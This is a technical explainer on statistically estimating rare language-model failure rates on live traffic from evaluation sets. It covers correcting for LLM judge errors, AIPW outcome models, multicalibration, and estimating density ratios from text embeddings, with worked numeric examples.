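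A judge's output can also serve as a feature of the outcome model instead of replacing the label. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research*, with an estimator that has the same algebraic form as AIPW. In one application, a language model predicted people's choices between vaccines with only 54% accuracy, but using its predictions and embeddings of its reasoning as features still halved the estimation error and reduced the number of human labels needed by more than 75%. A judge with a consistent bias can therefore still be useful to a developer, as long as its scores help to predict the real labels. When the labelled sample does not represent the target population, the method also needs a density ratio, and Lu and colleagues use a doubly robust version of their estimator when that ratio has to be estimated.

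## Labelling failures and predicting them from the prompt

So far, we have assumed that every label on an evaluation prompt is correct. In practice, a language model judge usually assigns most of the labels, because people are too slow and expensive to read every response. When failures are rare, a judge that is right 99.9% of the time can more than double the estimated failure rate. Rare failures also make the outcome model hard to fit, because it has to learn how often the language model fails on ordinary prompts from a few hundred failures, nearly all of them on adversarial prompts.

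### What judge errors do to a rare rate

Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good responses. In the three-type example, 58 of every 100,000 live responses are failures. The judge flags about 52 of them, along with about 100 good responses, so the measured rate is about 152 per 100,000.

| Type | True failure rate | Share the judge flags | Flags per 100,000 live prompts | False flags among them |
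|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02% | 0.118% | 114.4 | 97.0 |
| Sensitive | 1% | 0.999% | 29.0 | 2.9 |
| Adversarial | 10% | 9.09% | 9.1 | 0.1 |
| All | | | 152.5 | 99.9 |

The same judge looks excellent on the evaluation set, where it flags 4.9% of responses, 5.3% are failures, and 98% of its flags are correct. On live traffic only 34% of its flags are correct, because good responses outnumber failures by much more there. Correct density ratios don't fix this. Weighting the evaluation flags by them gives an accurate estimate of the judge's flag rate on live traffic, which is 152, but the developer wants the failure rate.

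Real judges can make far more false flags than this. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a method for making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, compared its judge with human annotators on 500 responses. The judge missed only 3 of 186 unsafe responses but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, or 13.7%. At that rate, live traffic would produce about 13,700 false flags per 100,000 responses. The true number would probably be much lower, because the judge flagged harmless responses for mentioning dangerous topics, which most live responses don't do. A false-positive rate from a safety test is therefore the wrong number to use for live traffic.

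### Correcting for known error rates

Let TPR be the share of failures that the judge flags and FPR the share of good responses that it flags. The judge's overall flag rate is

p = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) restates it for language-model failure rates. In the example, (152.5 − 100) / 0.899 recovers 58.4. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that labels at random.

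A developer can also correct each label before reweighting by replacing it with (flag − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). With the example's judge, a flagged response counts as 1.11 failures and an unflagged one as −0.0011. The average corrected label for prompt x is μ(x), so the developer can use these labels directly in the AIPW formula. This works only if the judge's two error rates are the same for every kind of prompt.

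The error rates themselves have to come from responses that people have also labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected estimate when the judge labels n responses and people check m₀ good responses and m₁ failures:

Var ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ² TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

When failures are rare, uncertainty about the judge's FPR adds far more error to the estimated failure rate than uncertainty about its TPR. Estimating TPR from the evaluation set's 265 failures would add a standard error of only about 1 per 100,000. Estimating FPR would add 51 per 100,000, nearly as large as the failure rate itself, even if people checked all 4,735 good responses in the evaluation set. Reducing that to 10 would take about 124,000 checked responses. Labelling a random sample of live responses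 would give the same precision with about 58,000 labels and no judge.

Lee and colleagues work out the condition under which a corrected judge is better than using the same human labels to measure the rate directly. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two responses, was accurate enough to meet it, although one judge did on an easier benchmark. If the true failure rate is 58 per 100,000 and the judge catches 90% of failures, the condition requires it to wrongly flag fewer than about 0.04% of good responses.

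Checking only the flagged responses takes people much less work. The judge flags about 243 of the 5,000 evaluation responses, and people can read all 243. This removes the false flags and leaves missed failures as the only judge errors, so the reweighted rate is about 53 instead of 58. Dividing by the TPR makes up the difference. This correction may be inaccurate because almost all the failures used to measure the TPR come from adversarial prompts, and the judge may miss a different share of failures on ordinary ones.

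### Why a judge's accuracy may change

The Rogan–Gladen correction is very sensitive to the false-positive rate when failures are rare. Suppose the developer measures a false-positive rate of 0.1% on evaluation prompts. If the false-positive rate on live prompts is 0.15%, the corrected estimate is 114 per 100,000, about twice the true failure rate. If it is 0.05%, the corrected estimate is about 3 per 100,000.

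Plenty of evidence shows that judges' error rates vary by much more than this. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, changed the style of the responses in a dataset and found that the share of harmful responses a judge missed rose by up to 24 percentage points. Test prompts that ask for role-play or unusual formatting can change the style of responses in the same way. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are also more consistent on explicit harms such as violence than on bad advice in regulated fields such as finance. That study did not check the judges against human labels, so it is weaker evidence about accuracy. The pattern is still worrying for a developer whose test prompts are mostly about violence but whose users mostly ask about taxes.

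*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels on responses from four models under several kinds of attack. People labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, so these were hard cases. The four judges' accuracy on them was, on average, only slightly better than chance, and it varied with the attack, the model and the type of harm. The study shows that error rates change a lot from one setting to another, but its accuracy figures don't apply to ordinary traffic, because judges are almost certainly more accurate on a typical response to a typical prompt.

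A judge's error rates also change with the model being judged. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge had a Youden's J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made Gemma look 33 points worse than Qwen, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. A developer who measures a judge's error rates on last year's model and reuses them for a new one takes the same risk. Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each model and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

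### The disagreement over prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference also uses human labels to correct a judge, but it relies on the average gap between the human and judge labels instead of the judge's TPR and FPR.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimator has a lower large-sample variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction whenever the judge is better than chance but imperfect. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, a tuned version gave 90% intervals about 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. Lee and colleagues nevertheless recommend Rogan–Gladen because it stays accurate when the failure rate differs between the labelled and unlabelled samples, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

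The two results don't contradict each other. Chen and colleagues assume that people label a random subset of the same responses, and they leave distribution shift to future work. Lee and colleagues allow the failure rate to shift, but their simulation holds the judge's error rates constant. In the three-type example, the average gap on evaluation prompts is 436 per 100,000. Adding it to the live flag rate of 152 gives 588, ten times the true rate, while Rogan–Gladen gives 58. So Lee and colleagues are right about this kind of shift, provided the error rates are constant. They were not constant in Fiedler's biology comparison. There, tuned prediction-powered inference, with human labels for each model, at least correctly put Gemma ahead, though by 15 points when the true lead was 4.8.

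Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, describe this choice for classifiers in general. One option is to assume that true failures have the same score distribution in both samples, and that good responses do too. This amplifies any change in the scores and can push an estimate to 0 or 100%. The other is to assume that a given score means the same chance of failure in both samples, which damps the change. They show that covariate shift alone does not guarantee this second assumption, because different texts can share a score and the mix of texts at each score can change. In the example, covariate shift holds exactly, yet the chance that a flag is correct falls from 98% to 34%. They also find that the choice matters less when the classifier is more accurate.

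Neither shortcut is safe for a rare failure, so it is better to keep human-checked labels as the outcome and use the judge only to help predict them. Chen and colleagues note that when a judge's errors vary with the input, the efficient estimator has the AIPW form, with the judge's label as an input to the outcome model.

### Fitting the outcome model

The outcome model can use any features that the developer can compute in the same way for evaluation and live prompts. Embeddings are the most general choice. Topic labels and the scores of a safety classifier run on the prompt contain less information, but there are few of them, and each is likely to be related to failure. Having few features matters because the number of failures, not the number of prompts, limits what the model can learn. An old rule of thumb for logistic regression is ten failures per coefficient, so 265 failures would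 support about 26 coefficients, while a model that uses embeddings may need thousands of coefficients.

Another useful feature is whether an earlier model failed on the same prompt. Developers often choose test prompts because an earlier model failed on them, so this feature can account for some of the extra difficulty that embeddings miss, but only if it is included in both the density ratio and the outcome model. If the developer kept only prompts that the earlier model failed on, the labels provide no information about prompts it handled well, which make up nearly all live traffic.

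Logistic regression models the log-odds of failure as a weighted sum of the features, log[μ̂/(1 − μ̂)] = a + b·φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of features. With more features than failures, an ordinary fit can usually separate the failures perfectly and predict probabilities near 0 and 1. Regularisation prevents this by adding a penalty, such as λ‖b‖², that keeps the coefficients small. Lu and colleagues used a strong penalty of this kind to fit 3,072-number embeddings to as few as 50 labels. The embeddings gave an average error of 16.5%, compared with 16.9% when the only feature from the language model was its predicted choice. This suggests that a good summary feature can predict almost as well as embeddings, though the study predicted vaccine choices, which are very different from rare failures.

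More flexible models, such as boosted decision trees or neural networks, can find combinations of features that a weighted sum misses. But they need more examples of failures to do this, and they have no more information about prompts unlike those in the evaluation set. The developer should compare candidates on held-out prompts using log loss, which penalises wrong probabilities. Accuracy is a poor measure because a model that never predicts a failure is right on 95% of the evaluation prompts.

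Developers sometimes train on all the failures and only a fraction r of the good responses, to balance the two classes. This multiplies the predicted odds of failure by 1/r, so multiplying them by r restores the original scale. With 265 failures and 265 of the 4,735 good responses, r is 0.056, and a predicted failure probability of 50% becomes 5.3%. Adjusting the odds again to match a guess at the lower live failure rate would be a mistake, because under covariate shift μ(x) is the same in both distributions and the different mix of prompts already lowers the average.

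A model may still need recalibration, so that about 2% of the prompts with a predicted 2% chance of failure do fail. Wu and Resnick describe two common methods. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve from the model's scores to the labels. Isotonic regression fits a curve that can take any shape as long as it never decreases as the score rises. With so few failures, Platt scaling is usually safer, because isotonic regression predicts a failure rate of exactly zero for every prompt that scores below the lowest-scoring failure. Most live prompts might score in that range.

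The developer has to do all of this without using the held-out fold, and has to keep near-duplicate prompts in the same fold. Prompts that share a template are easy to find if the developer kept records. To catch other near-duplicates, the developer can link any two prompts whose embeddings are very similar and assign each connected group to a single fold. Each fold also needs some failures.

### Extrapolating from adversarial to ordinary prompts

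An error of 0.1 percentage points in the predicted failure rate for ordinary prompts changes the estimate by 97 per 100,000, but the same error for adversarial prompts changes it by only 0.1 per 100,000. A model that predicts failures can therefore fit the evaluation set very well and still give an estimate that is off by more than the overall failure rate itself.

Suppose the model that predicts failures has a single feature, a risk score of 0 for ordinary prompts, 1 for sensitive prompts and 2 for adversarial ones. A logistic curve that passes exactly through the true failure rates for sensitive and adversarial prompts, 1% and 10%, predicts 0.092% for ordinary prompts, whose true rate is 0.02%. This error adds 70 per 100,000 to an estimate that should be 58. The size of the error depends on the arbitrary spacing of the risk scores. If ordinary prompts had scored −0.5 instead of 0, the same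 curve would have predicted 0.028% and added only about 7 per 100,000.

We can't tell from the labels which prediction is right. If ordinary prompts failed 0.092% of the time, there would be a 40% chance of seeing no failures among the 1,000 in the evaluation set. Seeing no failures in 1,000 prompts rules out only rates above about 0.3%, at the 95% level. At that rate, ordinary prompts alone would add 290 failures per 100,000, five times the true total.

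Regularisation can make this worse. A strong penalty pulls every prediction towards the evaluation set's average failure rate of 5.3%. If it pulls the prediction for ordinary prompts up to 0.5%, the estimate rises by 466 per 100,000. The AIPW correction removes such errors on average if the density ratios are right, but its standard error is about 44 per 100,000. Labelling more ordinary prompts would help far more than improving the model that predicts failures.

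### Using judge scores as a predictor

If the developer has the new model generate responses to live prompts, a judge can score them, and those scores can improve the outcome model. The judge has to score the evaluation responses in the same way. The outcome model becomes μ̂(x, s), the predicted probability of failure given the prompt x and the judge's score s, which replaces μ̂(x) in both terms of the AIPW formula.

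The density ratio still depends only on the prompt. For a given prompt, the same model writes the response and the same judge scores it, so the distribution of scores, k(s|x), is the same in evaluation and deployment. It therefore cancels:

Q(x) k(s|x) / [P(x) k(s|x)] = Q(x) / P(x) = w(x)

Adding the judge's score to the weights would add estimation error without correcting any real difference. Lu and colleagues assume there is no such difference by requiring the human label and the language model's output to have the same joint distribution given the other features. Guerdan and colleagues also leave the judge's score out of their weights. The cancellation is exact for the full prompt but may fail for an embedding of it. If live and evaluation prompts with similar embeddings get clearly different judge scores, the embedding is probably missing something that matters.

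How much the scores help depends on how often the judge wrongly flags good responses. In the example, a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of them would reduce the standard error only from 44 to about 41 per 100,000, even if the outcome model used the judge's labels perfectly. Among ordinary prompts, 85% of this judge's flags are false, so a flag is weak evidence of failure. A judge with the same TPR that wrongly flagged only 0.001% of good responses would reduce the standard error to about 18. For estimating rare failures, avoiding false flags on ordinary responses helps more than catching the last few failures.

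### Multicalibration

Ordinary calibration averages over the whole evaluation set, so a model can be calibrated overall while overestimating failures on medical questions and underestimating them on legal ones. Multicalibration requires calibration within many overlapping groups at once, such as medical questions, short prompts and prompts in Spanish. Computer scientists developed it to protect minority groups from biased predictions. Kim, Kern and colleagues (*Universal adaptability*, 2022) showed that it can also replace explicit density ratios for a family of shifts.

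Their definition replaces groups with weighting functions. A predictor μ̂ is multicalibrated for a class of functions C, with tolerance α, if every function c in C satisfies

|E_P[c(X)(Y − μ̂(X))]| ≤ α

A group is the special case where c is 1 for its members and 0 otherwise. Kim and colleagues note that this condition is a weaker version of multicalibration, often called multiaccuracy, and that it is enough for their main result. To fit such a predictor, an algorithm searches for a function c that violates the condition, adjusts the predictions to remove the error, and repeats until it finds no more violations.

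Averaging μ̂ over live prompts gives a bias of E_Q[μ̂(X) − μ(X)], which equals E_P[w(X)(μ̂(X) − Y)], where w is the true density ratio. If w is in C, the condition limits this bias to α, and the developer doesn't need to know which function in C it is. The same predictor also works for next month's traffic, or for a different group of customers, as long as the new density ratio is in C. With explicit weights, the developer would have to estimate a new ratio each time.

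The guarantee has conditions. The failure function must be the same in both distributions, as in every method so far. The class C must also contain the true density ratio or something close to it. For any c in C, the bias is at most

α + |E_P[(w − c)(μ − μ̂)]|

and the second term is the AIPW bias with c in place of the estimated ratio. Kim and colleagues state the result as a comparison: the estimate is nearly as good as the best weighting estimator in a chosen class. If every ratio in that class is badly wrong, the guarantee is worth little. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) similarly makes its guarantee under covariate shift depend on how closely the class can approximate the true ratio, and *HappyMap* (2023) extends the approach from averages to individual predictions and their uncertainty. If C contains only topics, for example, a predictor can be right for medical questions overall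 and wrong for the short ones that users mostly send.

Rare failures require a much smaller tolerance. An α of 0.01 might be excellent for a hospital's risk score, but here it allows an error of 1,000 per 100,000, so α would have to be around 0.0001 to be useful. The developer can only check the condition from labels, and with 5,000 evaluation prompts, the check for the true density ratio has the same standard error as before, 44 per 100,000. Searching over many functions also turns up violations that are only noise. Multicalibration removes the need to estimate one particular ratio, but it doesn't supply the failures on ordinary prompts that the evaluation data lacks.

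## Estimating density ratios from text embeddings

When each prompt is represented by a vector of several hundred numbers, it is very hard to estimate the density of evaluation prompts and the density of deployment prompts separately. Most methods instead estimate the ratio of the two densities directly from the two sets of embeddings. These methods differ in which errors they penalise, and the choice between them matters most when evaluation prompts look little like real traffic.

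### From a classifier to a ratio

The most common method trains a domain classifier, which predicts whether a prompt is live or comes from the evaluation set. Pool the n evaluation prompts and the N live prompts, and let g(x) be the probability that a prompt x from this pool is live. Bayes' rule gives

g(x) = N Q(x) / [N Q(x) + n P(x)]

Dividing by 1 − g(x) and rearranging gives the density ratio:

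w(x) = (n/N) × g(x) / [1 − g(x)]

The factor n/N corrects for the unequal sizes of the two samples. In the three-type example, the pool contains 97,000 live and 1,000 evaluation prompts of the ordinary type, so g is 0.9898 and the odds are 97. Multiplying the odds by 5,000/100,000 gives the correct ratio, 4.85. For adversarial prompts, the counts are 100 and 2,500, so the odds are 0.04 and the ratio is 0.002. Without the correction, every ratio would be 20 times too large, and the weighting estimate would be 1,168 per 100,000 instead of 58. Self-normalising the weights or giving the two samples equal total weight when training the classifier also removes this error.

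### Why a good classifier can give bad ratios

The usual measures of a classifier, accuracy and AUC, are poor guides to the quality of its density ratios. In the example, a classifier that labels every prompt as live is right 95% of the time. AUC is the chance that a random live prompt scores higher than a random evaluation prompt, so it depends only on how the classifier ranks prompts. Doubling the log-odds of every prediction leaves the AUC unchanged but raises the ratio for ordinary prompts from 4.85 to 470.

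The ratio has 1 − g(x) in its denominator, so small errors in g change it a lot when g is close to 1. If the classifier gives ordinary prompts a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.9898, their ratio falls to 2.45 and the weighting estimate includes only half of their failures. The classifier's log loss on these prompts rises only from 0.057 to 0.060. Errors near 0 also matter because adversarial prompts fail often. Raising their probability from 0.038 to 0.074 doubles their ratio and adds 10 per 100,000 to the estimate.

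A flexible classifier may also separate evaluation prompts from live traffic almost perfectly. Most evaluation prompts then get a ratio near zero, and the few that resemble live traffic get very large ones. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025), which trains a domain classifier on prompt embeddings, warns that the ratios can become highly unbalanced when the shift is large. If no evaluation prompt gets a large ratio, the AIPW estimate is close to the outcome model's average prediction.

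Platt scaling on held-out prompts can correct some of the classifier's miscalibration. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey of density-ratio methods, points out that a classifier's score can be trusted as a ratio only after a separate calibration check. That check has limited power here because a held-out fifth of the evaluation set contains about 200 ordinary prompts. This is enough to measure their average ratio to within about 7%, but not to check many kinds of ordinary prompt separately.

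Existing theory gives little assurance that these estimates are accurate at realistic sample sizes. Adil and Błasiok prove what they describe as the first guarantee for estimating an average with density ratios from logistic regression. It assumes that the log of the ratio is a linear function of D features, and it requires a number of samples proportional to B⁴D/ε⁸, where B measures how far apart the distributions are and ε is the error allowed. For an error of 10 per 100,000, 1/ε⁸ is 10³². The required sample size is an upper bound, and far fewer prompts may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't show this.

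### Fitting the ratio directly

Kernel mean matching, which dates from 2006, has no classifier. It looks for weights that make the evaluation prompts resemble live prompts on average:

minimise ‖(1/n) Σ_eval wᵢ φ(Xᵢ) − (1/N) Σ_live φ(X)‖²

Here φ(x) is a very long list of features defined implicitly by a kernel, which measures how similar two prompts are. The developer has to choose the kernel's bandwidth (how close two embeddings must be to count as similar) and usually a maximum weight. If the bandwidth is too small, each prompt resembles only itself and there is nothing to match, while if it is too large, the method matches little more than the average embedding. When embeddings have many dimensions, most pairs of prompts are about equally far apart, so there may be no good bandwidth in between.

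The basic version also produces weights only for the prompts it was fitted to. Hines and Miles (2025), in *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman–Riesz regression*, point out that this rules out ordinary cross-validation. It also makes cross-fitting awkward. Kernel mean matching often works well in practice, but Adil and Błasiok show that its standard analysis gives no better guarantee of sample efficiency than fitting a regression and averaging its predictions.

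Least-squares methods fit a function r(x) that can give a ratio for any prompt. They aim to minimise the squared error E_P[(r − w)²]. The true ratio w is unknown, but it appears only in the cross term E_P[r w], which equals E_Q[r], and in a constant. The developer can therefore minimise

½ E_P[r(X)²] − E_Q[r(X)]

using only averages over the two samples. In the popular version called uLSIF, r is a weighted sum of kernel functions with a penalty on the coefficients, so the solution comes from one system of linear equations. Held-out values of the same objective guide the choice of bandwidth and penalty. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) keeps this objective but fits a neural network, with added constraints on the calibration of the ratios and on their average square.

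The objective constrains r poorly where live prompts have no evaluation prompts nearby. Raising r there improves the second term, and no squared term limits the increase. The fitted value then depends on the shape of the model, which the survey describes as extrapolation rather than estimation. If the model is smooth, the error spreads to the nearest evaluation prompts, whose ratios AIPW uses.

A third approach, KLIEP, maximises the average of log r(X) over live prompts while keeping the average of r(X) over evaluation prompts equal to 1. This minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the live prompts and the reweighted evaluation prompts. KLIEP also uses kernel functions, centred on a limited number of prompts. In simulations in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025), KLIEP with 100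 centres produced ratios that approached 1 as the dimension rose. If every ratio were 1, a developer would simply report the raw evaluation rate, 5.3% in the example. A neural network did best in high dimensions, but its accuracy also fell as the dimension rose.

Hines and Miles show that the domain classifier, the least-squares method and KLIEP all minimise the same kind of loss, with different penalties for errors at large ratios. They compared four losses on simulated data with 20 covariates and 2,000 training observations. The true effect was 1, and the table gives the median bias due to errors in the ratios.

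| Loss | Relative penalty for errors near ratio t | Bias, boosted trees | Bias, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 | 0.244 | 0.078 |
| KL | 1/t | 0.188 | 0.045 |
| Logistic (domain classifier) | 1/[t(1 + t)] | 0.121 | 0.039 |
| Itakura–Saito | 1/t² | 0.076 | 0.034 |

Least squares did worst, perhaps because it overfits the largest ratios. When all the ratios were close to 1, the choice of loss made no clear difference. Hines and Miles recommend the logistic or Itakura–Saito loss when overlap is poor, which supports starting with a domain classifier. But 97.5% of the ratios in this test were below 2.84, and its 20 independent covariates are much easier to handle than an embedding.

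### Matching the averages that matter

The bias of AIPW is E_P[(ŵ − w)(μ − μ̂)], so the weights don't have to be right for every prompt. They only have to give the right weighted average of the outcome model's errors. Balancing weights take advantage of this. The developer chooses a list of features φ(x), such as the numbers in the embedding, and looks for weights that make the evaluation averages of those features match the live averages:

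minimise ‖(1/n) Σ_eval wᵢ φ(Xᵢ) − φ̄_live‖² + δ Σ wᵢ²

The penalty δ limits how much the weights can vary. If the failure function is linear in the features, matching the feature averages gives the right failure rate even if the individual weights are wrong.

Riesz regression leads to the same weights. Its name comes from the Riesz representer, a general term for a function that turns an average over one distribution into some other quantity of interest. The density ratio is one, because it turns an average over P into an average over Q. Bruns-Smith (2026), in *Two Approaches to Direct Estimation of Riesz Representers*, notes that the econometric method is identical to the least-squares method that computer scientists had proposed for density ratios in 2008. With r(x) = b·φ(x) and a squared penalty, the solution is

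b = (ΦᵀΦ/n + δI)⁻¹ φ̄_live

where Φ is the table of evaluation features and I is the identity matrix. (The scale of δ differs between the two formulas.) Unlike a bare list of weights, this gives a ratio for new prompts, so it works with cross-fitting.

Weights can balance the chosen features well and still give a badly wrong estimate. Take the risk score from the previous section, which is 0 for ordinary prompts, 1 for sensitive ones and 2 for adversarial ones. Its average is 1.3 in the evaluation set and 0.031 in live traffic. Among weights that average 1 and match the live average score, the least variable are 3.70 for ordinary prompts, 1.62 for sensitive ones and −0.46 for adversarial ones. They balance the score perfectly, but the estimated failure rate is −1,779 per 100,000. Matching the average score does not match the average failure rate, because the failure rate doesn't rise linearly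 with the score.

### When two models become one regression

The same example shows what can happen to double robustness. Bruns-Smith, Dukes and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented balancing weights as linear regression*, studied the AIPW estimator when the outcome model and the weights are both linear in the same features. They prove that the estimate equals the prediction of a single linear regression at the average live prompt. Its coefficient on feature j is

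(1 − aⱼ) × (outcome model's coefficient) + aⱼ × (least-squares coefficient)

where aⱼ is the fraction of the gap between the evaluation and live averages of feature j that the weights close. If the weights close every gap, every aⱼ is 1 and the outcome model drops out. The developer may have tuned that model carefully, but the answer is the one that ordinary least squares, with no regularisation, would have given. In the example, a least-squares line through the evaluation labels predicts −1,779 per 100,000 at a risk score of 0.031. AIPW with the perfectly balanced weights gives this same number whatever linear outcome model the developer starts from.

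Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty λ on the squared coefficients. If both parts are ridge regressions, AIPW is equivalent to one ridge regression with a smaller penalty,

γⱼ = δλ / (σⱼ² + λ + δ)

where σⱼ² measures how much feature j varies in the evaluation set, after a rotation that makes the features uncorrelated. The correction term therefore just undoes some of the outcome model's regularisation. The algebra holds for any coefficients, so cross-fitting does not avoid it. Giving the two models different features doesn't help either, because the result then applies to the combined list.

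The estimator is still doubly robust in the formal sense, because with suitable penalties the single regression is consistent if either the failure function or the density ratio is linear in the features. But both conditions depend on the same features, so they are not two independent chances to be right. Both are doubtful when the features are embeddings. The estimate also depends on the live prompts only through their average embedding, so two months of traffic with the same average would get the same estimate, even if one had many more extreme prompts.

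The exact result does not cover logistic regression or neural networks, so a developer who uses a logistic outcome model and a domain classifier avoids a complete collapse. The two models can still fail together if they share an embedding that leaves out something important.

Tuning δ can cause the collapse by accident. Bruns-Smith and colleagues compared three ways to choose δ across 36 simulated settings. Cross-validating the Riesz loss, as earlier work had suggested, set δ to exactly zero in 56% of draws, which turns AIPW into ordinary least squares. Its median error, relative to an ideal choice of δ, was 3,454, compared with 0.39 for cross-validating the imbalance in the features and 0.58 for setting δ equal to the outcome model's penalty. One of the latter two methods was best in 35 of the 36 settings, so either is a reasonable default.

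Another common safeguard is to forbid negative weights. Bruns-Smith and colleagues show that this is equivalent to dropping the prompts whose weight is zero and fitting least squares to the rest. In the risk-score example, the weights become 4.85, 0.10 and 0, and the estimate becomes 50 per 100,000. This is much closer to the true rate of 58, mainly because the regression line is no longer fitted to the adversarial prompts.

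### The density chasm

All of these methods have trouble when the two distributions are very far apart. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which is the average of log w(X) over live prompts, in nats. In their experiments, ratios from a classifier were usually accurate up to about 20 nats and often severely wrong beyond that.

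The divergence in the three-type example is only 1.5 nats, but small differences add up across the many coordinates of an embedding. If the 768 numbers in an embedding were independent and normally distributed, shifting the mean of each by 0.23 standard deviations would produce a divergence of 20 nats. A typical live prompt would then be roughly 500 million times as common in deployment as in evaluation. Correlations between the coordinates of real embeddings can make the divergence smaller or larger.

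A classifier fails here because it can separate the samples almost perfectly. Very different ratios then give nearly the same loss, and the few prompts that could distinguish them are missing from the data. Rhodes and colleagues showed this with a very narrow and a very wide normal distribution. Their classifier had one parameter and could represent the true ratio exactly, yet its estimate was far off with 10,000 samples. Exponential increases in sample size reduced the error only linearly.

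Their solution, telescoping, splits one large ratio into a product of smaller ones:

Q/P = (Q/M₁) × (M₁/M₂) × … × (Mₖ/P)

A ratio of a million, for example, could be the product of six ratios of 10. The developer samples from the intermediate distributions, called waymarks, by mixing a live embedding x with an evaluation embedding x′. The k-th mixture is √(1 − αₖ²) x + αₖ x′, where αₖ rises from 0 to 1 along the chain. A separate classifier estimates each small ratio, and the classifiers usually share most of their parameters.

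On the problem with two normal distributions, telescoping did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. In another test, it stayed accurate at 80 nats in 320 dimensions, while the single classifier became severely inaccurate above 20 nats. But both tests used normally distributed data and models with the right form for it, and nobody knows the right form for prompt embeddings.

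*Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes a flaw in this method. Each classifier trains only on samples from two neighbouring waymarks, but the method multiplies the classifiers' ratios at real prompts, which may look nothing like those samples. In a one-dimensional example with three waymarks, every classifier was accurate on its own training distribution but inaccurate on the two original distributions, so the product was wrong. Rhodes and colleagues had noted this possible mismatch earlier but had not found it to be a problem in their experiments.

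Srivastava and colleagues propose training one classifier on all the samples at once. It has a class for live prompts, a class for evaluation prompts and one or more classes for auxiliary distributions that overlap both. The classifier computes a score h for each class and turns the scores into probabilities, and the log of the density ratio is a simple difference:

log w(x) = h_live(x) − h_eval(x)

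One model is trained on samples from every distribution, so it never has to estimate a ratio in a region where it had no training data. This version did better than telescoping in their tests and is the safer of the two to try.

Both methods help most when the sets overlap but a classifier exaggerates the difference between them, because neither method can create overlap where there is none.

### Ratios with no upper limit

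Older theory mostly assumed that the density ratio has a fixed maximum, which is hard to defend for text. Recent work relaxes this. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, first estimate the relative density ratio, which compares live prompts with a mixture of both kinds:

v(x) = Q(x) / [αQ(x) + (1 − α)P(x)]

The ratio v can never exceed 1/α. The method caps the estimate of v and then converts it to the ordinary density ratio with w = (1 − α)v / (1 − αv). With α = ½, v is twice the output of a domain classifier trained on equally weighted samples, so converting either one to w is equally sensitive to small errors near the top of its range. A true ratio of 1,000 corresponds to v = 1.998, but an estimate of 1.999 would convert to about 2,000. The cap limits these errors but adds bias.

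Their guarantees require w raised to some power above 2 to have a finite average, and the relative ratio to be smooth. The guarantees for learning a good predictor also require the number of unlabelled prompts from both distributions to grow as a power of the number of labelled ones. Live prompts are plentiful, but a developer with a hand-written evaluation set can't easily produce many more prompts from that set's distribution.

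Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, prove nearly optimal error rates for least-squares and logistic estimates without assuming that the true ratio has a maximum, provided that very large ratios are rare enough. *Hellinger Decision Trees for Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) gives a finite-sample bound for a tree-based method that caps the fitted log-ratio, without assuming a cap on the true one. These results remove an unrealistic assumption, but density ratios are still harder to estimate in high dimensions.

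In simulations by Xu and colleagues, a regression fitted without weights could predict better on the target distribution than a reweighted one, even when the weights were exactly right. Reweighting makes the fit noisier, and a flexible model may not need it. A developer can therefore reasonably fit the outcome model to unweighted labels and use the density ratios only in the correction term.

### Reducing the embedding first

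Reducing the number of dimensions makes the ratio easier to estimate, but it can cause bias if it discards a feature that affects failure. Some information is lost even earlier, when long texts are truncated to fit the embedding model. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) used a model that accepts 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so about 1% of prompts and 6–7% of responses were truncated. A developer whose prompts are whole conversations would lose more.

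Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most. It is simple and uses no labels. *Fisher Random Walk* (2025) used it to reduce the embeddings of test questions before estimating a ratio between two topics, college medicine and clinical knowledge. After reweighting, comparisons of language models on one topic closely matched the results on the other, but the shift between these neighbouring subjects was moderate. PCA can also discard information the developer needs, because the directions with the most variation may reflect language or length, while a small difference in wording determines whether a request is dangerous.

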